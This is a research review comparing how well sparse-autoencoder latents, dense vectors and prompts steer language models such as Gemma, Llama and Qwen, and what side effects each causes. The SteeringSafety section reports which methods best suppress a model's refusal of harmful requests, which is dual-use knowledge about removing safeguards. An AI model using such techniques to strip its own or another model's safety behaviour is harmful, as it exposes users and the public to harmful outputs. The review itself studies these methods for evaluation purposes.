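Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. They steered the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and small GPT models wrote most of those descriptions. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

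Sparse steering used none of these texts. It added the decoder direction of the latent whose description had supplied the concept. The dense methods computed or trained a direction from the 144 texts. A linear probe's direction, for example, is trained only to separate the two kinds of text. ReFT-r1, which Wu's group introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and, when added, to make texts that contain the concept more probable. The comparison also included a prompt written by a language model and several kinds of fine-tuning, such as LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights.

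Each method steered the model on ten everyday instructions for every concept. A GPT-4o-mini judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any of them is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, give examples. With an alcohol latent turned up, the model correctly said that "good evening" in French is "bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so the overall score is 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. With a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This got 2, 0 and 1. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0.

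Some answers can therefore be good even when the average is low. SAE latents averaged 0.165 in AxBench, which could mean that 11 answers in 100 scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. The table shows the main results.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
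| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Difference-in-means vectors did better than SAE latents at all four layers, but only slightly at the later layer of each model. They won 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. ReFT-r1 won 82% of its comparisons with the latents. Prompting beat every form of steering, by a much larger margin on the bigger model.

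On Gemma-2-2B, Wu's group had to use SAEs trained on the base model rather than the chat model, which put them at a disadvantage. This can't be the main reason they did worse, because at layer 20 SAEs trailed difference in means by even more on Gemma-2-9B, where the SAE was trained on the chat model.

### Steering with well-matched latents

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of the latents. They labelled latents with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent matches the tag "baseball", for instance, if it fires often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. To measure the match, they used a modified F1 score:

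2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

Here TP counts the tagged posts on which the latent fires, FN the tagged posts it misses, and FP the untagged posts on which it fires. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so each false positive counts as much as about ten misses. This favours latents that fire on little besides the tagged topic.

They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that hardly changed the model's output by Arad and colleagues' measure. They then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They repeated this for 11 forums at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and chose each pair's steering strength separately from 20 values.

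On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA did on this model in AxBench (roughly 0.6). Random latents with their original descriptions scored about as badly as before. Prompting still scored higher overall, but most of its lead disappeared when only the presence of the concept counted. Steering with the latents, which Jørgensen and Hansen call "controlled damage", lost points mainly because it made answers less relevant or less fluent.

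The steering test included only tags with a good latent, so its scores measure how well good latents work, not how many concepts have one. At most 550 pairs per layer passed this selection, from a dictionary of 131,000 latents. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public SAEs.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, which are often obscure, while the latents were scored on simpler topics such as baseball and dinosaurs. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also did not compute difference-in-means vectors for the tags, so it is unclear whether a well-chosen latent beats a simple dense vector for the same concept.

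Jørgensen and Hansen also tested whether sparsity explained the improvement. Their main SAEs had only about ten active latents per token, fewer than the SAEs in AxBench had, and Wang and colleagues' results had suggested that interpretable latents are most useful for steering in very sparse dictionaries. But when Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the experiment with less sparse SAEs, the scores changed little.

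This result is also some evidence against Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that too few active latents make sparse steering worse. Ten active latents is far below the 200 or so that seemed best for a smaller Gemma model, yet the selected latents steered well. A very sparse dictionary might still have fewer good latents overall, which a test of the best 50 pairs would not reveal.

### Side effects and other languages

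AxBench penalises irrelevant and clumsy answers but does not test whether steering makes a model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, which measures many more side effects, including some beyond the safety behaviours that SteeringSafety covers. The paper compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on AxBench's concepts and the same two Gemma models, applying every single-layer method at layer 20.

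SteerScope has 15 measures. One scores the presence of the concept, and eleven cover side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, exact instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful and harmless requests. The other three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. Yang's group summarises the side effects by expressing each loss as a share of the measure's full range and averaging the eleven, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

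No activation steering method introduced the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which trains vectors at every layer to imitate a prompt. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but its average side effect was 0.12. The result doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang's group tried a million random weightings. Even among those that put most of the weight on a few measures, 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one produced no method that beat prompting on both concept strength and side effects.

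A steering vector can still be a better choice than a prompt when an operator needs a stronger effect. A prompt has one fixed strength in these tests, while the operator can increase the vector's strength and accept the damage that causes.

The table compares SAE latents with dense vectors, using the detailed results for 50 concepts. It shows how scores change from the unsteered model on English instructions. All scores run from 0 to 2.

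| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B, ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2B, difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2B, SAE latent | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B, ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 9B, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
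| 9B, SAE latent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

SAE latents showed no sign of being more selective than difference-in-means vectors. A more selective control should do less damage for a given effect, even if the effect is weak. For each point of concept score gained on the smaller model, SAE latents lost 1.8 points of relevance and fluency combined, and difference-in-means vectors lost 1.7. On the larger model, the losses were 2.7 and 1.1. The comparison is rough, because damage may not grow in proportion to the effect and the two methods used different steering strengths.

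Some side effects depended on the direction of steering. At low strengths, certain vectors improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score, and reversing them removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. General disturbance would probably lower the score in both directions, so Yang and colleagues think the steered concept and the ability are entangled in the model.

Steering built from English texts was also tested on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. If a latent represents a concept separately from the language, it should transfer better than a vector that includes features of English. Transfer is measured as the average gain in overall score in the other languages divided by the gain in English. Prompting kept all of its gain on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one. Difference-in-means vectors kept 46% and 88%, and ReFT-r1 kept 66% and 61%.

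Yang's group gives no percentage for SAE latents because the English gains were below 0.1, too small for a stable ratio. The gain fell from 0.074 to 0.039 on the smaller model, by about the same proportion as with difference in means, and rose from 0.079 to 0.088 on the larger one. This is too little evidence to show an advantage for either method.

With most methods, the concept still appeared in the other languages, but answer quality fell more. On Gemma-2-2B, the loss of relevance roughly doubled for both SAE latents and difference-in-means vectors, which a test that checked only for the concept would not have detected.

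### The cost in accuracy

Auto Steer, a commercial tool offered by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how much damage sparse steering can do at its default settings. It turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several SAE latents. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds latents that distinguish them, and optimises each latent's value. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the request to the prompt.

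The experiment covered 14 behaviours on two Llama models, using 171 MMLU multiple-choice questions, three from each subject. The models had to explain their reasoning before answering. A judge rated each explanation out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour, and again out of 5 for coherence.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
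| 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Accuracy stayed at 61% when Auto Steer made the smaller model more concise, but fell to 25%, about what guessing would give, when it made the model more educational. Some of these errors may not reflect lost knowledge, since an explanation that never reached a valid answer counted as wrong.

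Prompting looks better here partly because it changed the model's behaviour so little. On the larger model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so its high accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if a prompt had the same effect as Auto Steer. Several behaviours, such as being professional or analytical, were already strong without any request, which left little room for improvement.

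Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength and didn't test any dense vectors. A weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy, and a dense vector with an equally strong effect might have done just as much damage. Their results are a good reason not to trust the default settings, but they can't show that using SAE latents caused the damage.

### Why SAE latents score badly

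Sparse steering can fail in these tests for four reasons. The chosen latent may detect a concept without causing the model to produce it. The latent may be mislabeled, so that steering with it produces something other than what the label describes. The steering strength may be wrong. Or the dictionary may have no latent for the concept.

There is good evidence that many latents in AxBench were poor choices for steering. Arad and colleagues raised the scores considerably by discarding latents that had little effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the latents they had selected steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their original descriptions, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement.

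Choosing a latent by how well it detects a concept isn't enough, though. When Wu and colleagues did this using their labelled texts, the chosen latents ranked a text with the concept above one without it 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the original latents, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose latents by detection and got much better results, probably because they could discard a concept when no latent matched it well, while Wu's group had to pick a latent for every concept.

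Wrong labels also lower scores. AxBench describes each latent based on the inputs that activate it, and notes that these descriptions tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Even a Stack Exchange tag can be the wrong label. For example, the latent matched to "equipment" made the model recommend comfortable shoes when the user asked about eco-friendly holidays, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In other cases the judge may be wrong. Turning up a latent for Spain produced a code comment in Spanish, which also scored 0.

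The choice of steering strength explains less of the AxBench result. Wu's group had already chosen the best of 14 strengths for each concept, using five instructions to choose it and five others to score it, although Jørgensen and Hansen present their separate strength for each latent as an improvement on AxBench. Clamping the latents instead of adding their directions lowered the average score to 0.088.

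Steering strength may matter more in SteerScope, because each method had to use one multiplier for all concepts. At the same layers, SAE latents scored 0.151 and 0.191 in AxBench but gained only 0.074 and 0.079 over the unsteered model in SteerScope. Difference-in-means vectors did not drop in the same way. A shared multiplier would have this effect if latents vary more than dense vectors in the strength they need. But SteerScope also used fewer concepts for these figures and subtracted the unsteered model's score, so the comparison is only suggestive.

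None of these tests can show how often a concept is missing from the dictionary. AxBench took its concepts from the dictionary's labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen removed tags without a good match. Sprejer's group did choose its behaviours in advance, and Auto Steer could produce even those absent from ordinary answers, such as humour. But Auto Steer combined several latents and did a lot of damage, so this doesn't show that humour has its own latent.

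A better test would start with a list of concepts chosen independently of any SAE, such as the one Xu and colleagues used to compare prompts and dense vectors. For each concept, researchers could steer with many candidate latents at many strengths. If none worked, the dictionary would probably lack a usable latent for that concept. If one worked but the usual selection method missed it, the problem would be the selection method.

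### Labels, training and disentanglement

ReFT-r1 differs from an SAE latent in training as well as density, so its better steering results in AxBench don't by themselves show that entangled vectors make better controls than disentangled features. ReFT-r1 learns from labelled examples of the concept, and its training rewards a direction for making the model produce such text, while SAE training uses neither the labels nor that objective.

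The results for other dense methods show that these differences matter. Difference in means and the linear probe use the same labelled texts as ReFT-r1, but difference in means scored 0.239, above the SAE latents' 0.165, and the linear probe scored 0.098, below it. ReFT-r1's lead over difference in means is about four times as large as difference in means' lead over SAE latents. A dense method that uses labelled data therefore does not necessarily steer well.

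Training on the output seems to help most, and a result from Xu and colleagues also suggests this. RePS trains a vector on pairs of answers with and without the target. On their narrowest targets, where difference-in-means vectors almost always failed, it scored between 1.6 and 2.1 out of 4 on Gemma-2-9B. A single vector can therefore steer toward narrow targets much better than the difference-in-means results suggest.

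Even this kind of training can fail for technical reasons. A simpler method, which trains a vector to make the example texts more likely, scored 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B in AxBench. At the same layer in SteerScope, a version of the method gained 0.36. That difference is larger than the gap between SAE latents and difference in means in either benchmark, so a small lead for one family of methods is weak evidence about disentanglement.

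A learned dense vector may also be more disentangled than the word "dense" suggests, because training could find the direction that the model uses for a concept. Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of ReFT-r1 directions, with one named direction for each of about 16,000 concepts. They then fitted a single map, a matrix plus an offset, from the directions in one Gemma model to those in another, leaving out the 500 test concepts. Directions mapped from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.444, compared with 0.509 for directions trained on the smaller model. Directions mapped from the smaller model to the larger one scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for directions trained on the larger model.

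This probably wouldn't work so well if the directions were mostly accidents of training in one model. But the two models learned from the same example texts, so any unwanted pattern in those texts could also have carried over. Wu's group didn't measure how many other concepts the directions change, so the directions may or may not be well separated.

A good score for an SAE is equally hard to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed. They scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, about as well as fully trained SAEs and not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing. An SAE can therefore match a fully trained one on this test even if its decoder has learned none of the model's features.

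To isolate the effect of the dictionary, a sparse and a dense method would need the same labels and training objective. *YaPO* (2026) comes close. It learns a vector v of changes to SAE latents, using the objective of an earlier method that learns a dense vector from preferred and rejected answers.

If a steering vector v is added to an SAE's latent values, the decoder D turns it into the change Dv in the activation, which is a dense vector. A dictionary with more latents than the activation has dimensions can usually produce any dense vector this way. The SAE then affects which vector results from training but usually doesn't restrict which vectors are possible. Limiting v to a few latents would make the choice of dictionary matter more, because most dense vectors could no longer be produced.

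The scoring would have to change as well. AxBench's detection test includes hard cases in which a word has a different meaning from the target concept, but its steering test doesn't. A vector meant to make the model write about river banks could also make it more likely to write about financial banks on other prompts, and its score wouldn't fall as long as the answers to the test instructions stayed relevant and fluent. SteerScope would detect if the model became worse at mathematics, but it doesn't check closely related concepts either. Disentangled features should keep such concepts apart, so a fair comparison would steer towards one meaning and count how often the other appears.

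## How large side effects are and whether they can be forecast

In most steering studies, researchers check only a few side effects chosen in advance, which isn't enough to learn how common side effects are. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues steered 67 behaviours and measured how each intervention affected all the others. They then tried to forecast the results without steering.

### The cross-effect matrix

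The behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy, making minimal changes to code and refusing borderline requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept a vector only if it moved the behaviour it was computed for in the right direction.

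They applied each vector at five strengths, from a push against the behaviour to an equally strong push towards it. The strongest pushes were the largest that left the text coherent. At each strength the model answered each of 96 prompts four times. The prompts covered six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests, because a behaviour such as refusal can't change on prompts that no model would refuse. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4.

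For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j at the different strengths of vector i. The average slope is the entry Mᵢⱼ of the cross-effect matrix. If wᵢ is the distance between the lowest and highest strength, the size of the effect is

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

Suppose the strengths of the analogy vector run from −2 to 2, and the humour score rises by 0.1 for each unit. The vector's effect on humour is then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Each row of the matrix lists one vector's effects on all the scores, so Mᵢⱼ is a measured version of the product gⱼ·vᵢ from the response matrix.

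| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that moved their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Chance can't explain these effects, since random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. The true share of affected pairs may be higher, because the experiment could not detect effects much below 0.1.

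The typical side effect is small, at 0.25 points, or about 8% of the range from 1 to 4. That is the change between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering, so an operator who steers in one direction from zero would see roughly half of it. But a typical vector has between 22 and 33 side effects, and some are large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varies widely between vectors. On the same model, the initiative vector affected 36 other behaviours and the vector for detecting harmful intent affected nine.

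These results all depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with it on a sample of answers (rank correlation 0.93). Its agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings reached the researchers' own standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours. Some of the measured side effects may therefore be changes that people would describe differently or not notice.

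### One dominant pattern

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that increase initiative also tend to produce more examples and fuller explanations, and to make minimal answers rarer. Other vectors do the reverse. Mathematically, much of the matrix is close to

Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ measures how much vector i makes answers more elaborate and bⱼ measures how much the score for behaviour j rises when answers become more elaborate.

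The judge might produce such a pattern by giving long answers higher scores on everything. To check this, Ong and colleagues had the judge score unsteered answers, and the strongest pattern in those scores explained at most 10% of the variance. A model based on answer length explained no more than 19% of the side effects. Steering therefore seems to cause most of the pattern.

This could make side effects easier to correct. If much of the damage comes from answers becoming too elaborate or too terse, one additional vector might cancel a large part of it, without separate corrections for some thirty behaviours. But between 43% and 50% of the individual side effects come mostly from something else. In the two Gemma models, changes in elaboration account for only about 40% of the squared size of the effects on core safety behaviours, so correcting for them would leave much of the safety problem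 in place.

### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

Before steering, researchers often compute the cosine similarity between the planned vector and the vector for a behaviour that should stay the same. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best of several corrected versions reached 23%, but which version was best depended on the model, so choosing one required measuring the side effects it was supposed to predict.

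Side effects are hard to forecast partly because steering towards behaviour A often affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs in which each vector significantly affected the other's behaviour, between 18% and 26% had effects of opposite sign. No similarity measure can predict this difference, because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A.

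For example, suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and each behaviour changes by the dot product of the steering vector with g_A = (1, −1) or g_B = (0.5, 1), respectively. Steering with v_A raises A by 1 and B by 0.5. Steering with v_B raises B by 1.1 but lowers A by 0.2. The side effects differ even though the cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.6 in both cases, because the direction that induces a behaviour isn't the direction to which that behaviour responds most strongly.

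Asymmetry explains only part of why cosine similarity does so badly. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and a similarity measure can capture only the symmetric part. Ong and colleagues calculate that the antisymmetric part makes up 35% to 41% of the total squared size. Their calculation includes each vector's effect on its own behaviour, which makes the share smaller than it is for side effects alone. Even so, a good symmetric measure could probably explain well over 23%, so cosine similarity also misses much of what the two directions have in common.

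The check fails for refusal in particular, because vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not increase refusal more. The correlation between similarity and the increase in refusal was slightly negative in all three models, so low similarity is not evidence that a steering vector is safe.

### Forecasting from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues' forecast treats the behaviour being steered and the behaviour being affected differently:

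M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼ·(Wvᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the steering vector. The matrix W predicts how a change at the steered layer alters the activation four or five layers later, and the linear probe rⱼ estimates behaviour j from that later activation. The researchers used 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model to fit W to predict the later activation from the earlier one, and the probes to predict the judge's scores.

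Suppose that v = (1, 0), that W turns it into (1, 0.5), and that the probe for politeness is (−0.2, 0.8). Applying the probe directly to v gives −0.2, a forecast that politeness will fall. Applying it after W gives −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, a forecast that politeness will rise. The second forecast, rⱼ·(Wvᵢ), also equals (Wᵀrⱼ)·vᵢ, so Wᵀrⱼ estimates gⱼ, the response of behaviour j. Chalnev and colleagues also estimated responses, but they had to steer with 50,000 vectors.

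Because W and the probes are fitted to unsteered text, they reflect correlations in that text, which may differ from what steering causes. For example, if elaborate answers are usually polite, the politeness probe may partly measure elaboration, and the forecast will predict more politeness for any vector that makes answers longer.

The table shows the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects for new vectors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly, from the largest decrease to the largest increase.

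| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector's measured effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When the affected behaviour was new, the forecast scored between 0.27 and 0.37. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised well. Across all 67 behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.30.

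The forecast looks better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the tenth of side effects it expected to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity got the sign right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the differences between the two methods were too small to rule out chance. The full forecast does rank side effects better, and it covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

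Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers replaced W's prediction with the change that steering caused in the later activation, the scores improved clearly only on Gemma-3-12B. When they also refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other vectors, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This suggests that developers could measure the side effects of one set of vectors and refit the probes to them. For each new vector, they would then only need to steer the model and record its activations, without a judge scoring thousands of answers.

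### Whether the forecasts are good enough

The forecasts are too weak to show that a vector is safe, because they miss many large side effects. If an operator tests only the tenth of side effects with the largest forecasts, the tests will cover 18% to 23% of the tenth that are actually largest, compared with 10% if the operator picks at random. Testing the half with the largest forecasts would cover 62% to 69%, compared with 50% at random. When the forecast catches a large side effect at the strictest setting, it gets the sign right at least 90% of the time, so its warnings are worth checking.

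It would often be better to start with behaviours that are easy to disturb than with those the forecast ranks highest. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the vector alone explains at most 15%. When Ong and colleagues picked the five behaviours that other vectors had changed most on average, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast's top five. However, making this list requires first measuring many vectors on the same model.

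Safety behaviours are especially hard to forecast. For four core safety behaviours, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B. For a broader set of ten, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.07, worse than using each behaviour's average as the forecast.

Forecasting also saves little work for a single vector. Measuring one directly takes 5 × 4 × 96 = 1,920 answers, about as many as the forecast needs for training. Forecasting saves more work when an operator has many candidates, since the same W and probes work for all of them. The length of Wvᵢ gives a rough estimate of a vector's total side effects. It ranked vectors with a correlation of 0.51 to 0.79, or 0.27 to 0.60 after adjusting for their different strengths. An operator could use it to discard the worst candidates, then measure the rest before using any.

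### Differences between methods and models

Ong and colleagues built all their vectors the same way, whereas in SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues compared five dense methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less (make fewer unsupported or contradictory statements) and to show less social bias. Suppressing refusal tests how easily someone could remove the safeguard. They did not steer towards refusal, because this is known to make models refuse everything.

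The methods differ in how they find a direction and what they do with it:

- DIM removes the difference-in-means direction from the activations throughout the model.
- ACE removes the same kind of direction at one layer, then puts back the average amount found in examples without the behaviour.
- CAA computes a difference-in-means vector from multiple-choice questions and adds it after the user's instruction.
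- PCA adds the direction along which the examples' activations vary most.
- LAT takes differences between randomly paired examples, finds the main direction among them, and adds such directions at several layers.

Each ratio in the table is the share of the remaining gap that a method closed, divided by the method's root-mean-square side effect. For example, a method that closed 58% of the gap and typically changed everything else by six percentage points would have a ratio of 9.7. A negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse.

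| Steered behaviour and model | ACE | DIM | CAA | LAT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma | 6.0 | – | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Refusal, Llama | 7.9 | 6.7 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 9.7 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
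| Bias, Gemma | 2.0 | 5.2 | −0.4 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Bias, Llama | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Bias, Qwen | 2.2 | 6.9 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

DIM has no refusal score for Gemma because every setting changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. ACE and DIM were clearly best at suppressing refusal, but neither did well on hallucination. LAT had the best ratio for bias in two models, although no method closed more than 20% of the gap there. The results give no reason to expect a method that works for one behaviour or model to work for another.

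Side effects were also larger for some behaviours than others. On average, suppressing refusal changed social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to keep users talking, by 12.9 percentage points. It changed moral judgement by 9.7 points and reasoning by only 0.9, so a check of reasoning alone would have missed nearly all of the side effects. Some changes were also hard to anticipate. For example, reducing hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

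Of 990 measurements outside the target behaviours, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84% of the total squared side effects. An improved score can also come from an unintended change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, a difference that an overall bias score would not show.

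Siu and colleagues normally discarded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but its side effects often more than doubled. They then replaced the filter with CAST-style conditional steering. For refusal, this preserved the gain in effectiveness and brought side effects almost back to their level with the filter. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added few side effects.

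Conditional steering did not help with bias. Siu and colleagues think the rule applied steering too often because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions. This may not be the whole explanation, because in Llama the rule for implicit bias separated the two kinds of prompt well, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97. The rule may have learned to recognise multiple-choice questions, which also appear in many of the tests for side effects. For hallucination, conditional steering still had some side effects in Llama, where steering against contradictions of the supplied text increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgement.

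Steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the steered model passes the usual checks. Goyal and Daumé found this when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests.

### Side effects of SAE latents

SteeringSafety doesn't test SAE latents, but Anthropic had already found that they have side effects too. In October 2024, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics. The model's performance on general knowledge and medical questions held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the researchers.

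Side effects appeared even within that range. Raising the strength of a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by almost 22%. A latent specifically about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only about 4%. The abortion latent didn't appear to fire on text about immigration, so nobody could have predicted its effect on immigration answers from the examples that activate it.

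A better dictionary might not remove these side effects. The model may have learned that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, so steering even a latent that represents only the first view could change answers about the second.

Broad effects can also be useful. Steering towards neutrality or multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories that Anthropic measured, and the latent for multiple perspectives did so without lowering accuracy on the bias test. In a few preliminary tests, prompts produced a similar balance of wanted and unwanted effects. Anthropic did not compare the latents with dense vectors. It sampled only ten answers per question, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien et al., 2024) found that steering a model towards refusing harmful requests also made it worse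 at unrelated tasks.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan tested 300 latents in each of four models. The tests measured whether each latent changed the next-token scores the same way in different contexts, and how many later latents it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output. Duan predicted both measures from facts available in advance, such as how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours, which other latents fire with it, and which tokens it directly favours.

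Duan then ranked new latents by how cleanly they should steer and compared the top and bottom groups on new text. In GPT-2 small, the top group was more consistent and disturbed fewer other latents. Only the gain in consistency was reliable in Pythia-70M, and only the reduction in disturbed latents was reliable in Llama-3.1-8B. The result for Gemma-2-2B was partial. An operator could use this method to choose among latents, but would have to refit it for each model. The method also counts disturbed latents rather than changed behaviours, so steering with a latent that disturbs very few others might still make a model less honest.

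Forecasts of steering's effects can be much more accurate for one answer than for a whole conversation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares attribution scores for latents with the measured effect of steering on the probability of a particular answer. The score and the effect had the same sign for 753 of 756 combinations of task and latent, and for 712 when steering was five times as strong.

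### Comparing methods at equal effect

Researchers can learn whether latents have fewer side effects than dense vectors only by adjusting each method's strength until both change the target equally. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Ong and colleagues and Siu and colleagues tested only dense methods, and Anthropic tested only latents. AxBench and SteerScope include both, but AxBench's scores and SteerScope's composite side effects come from methods that changed the target by different amounts.

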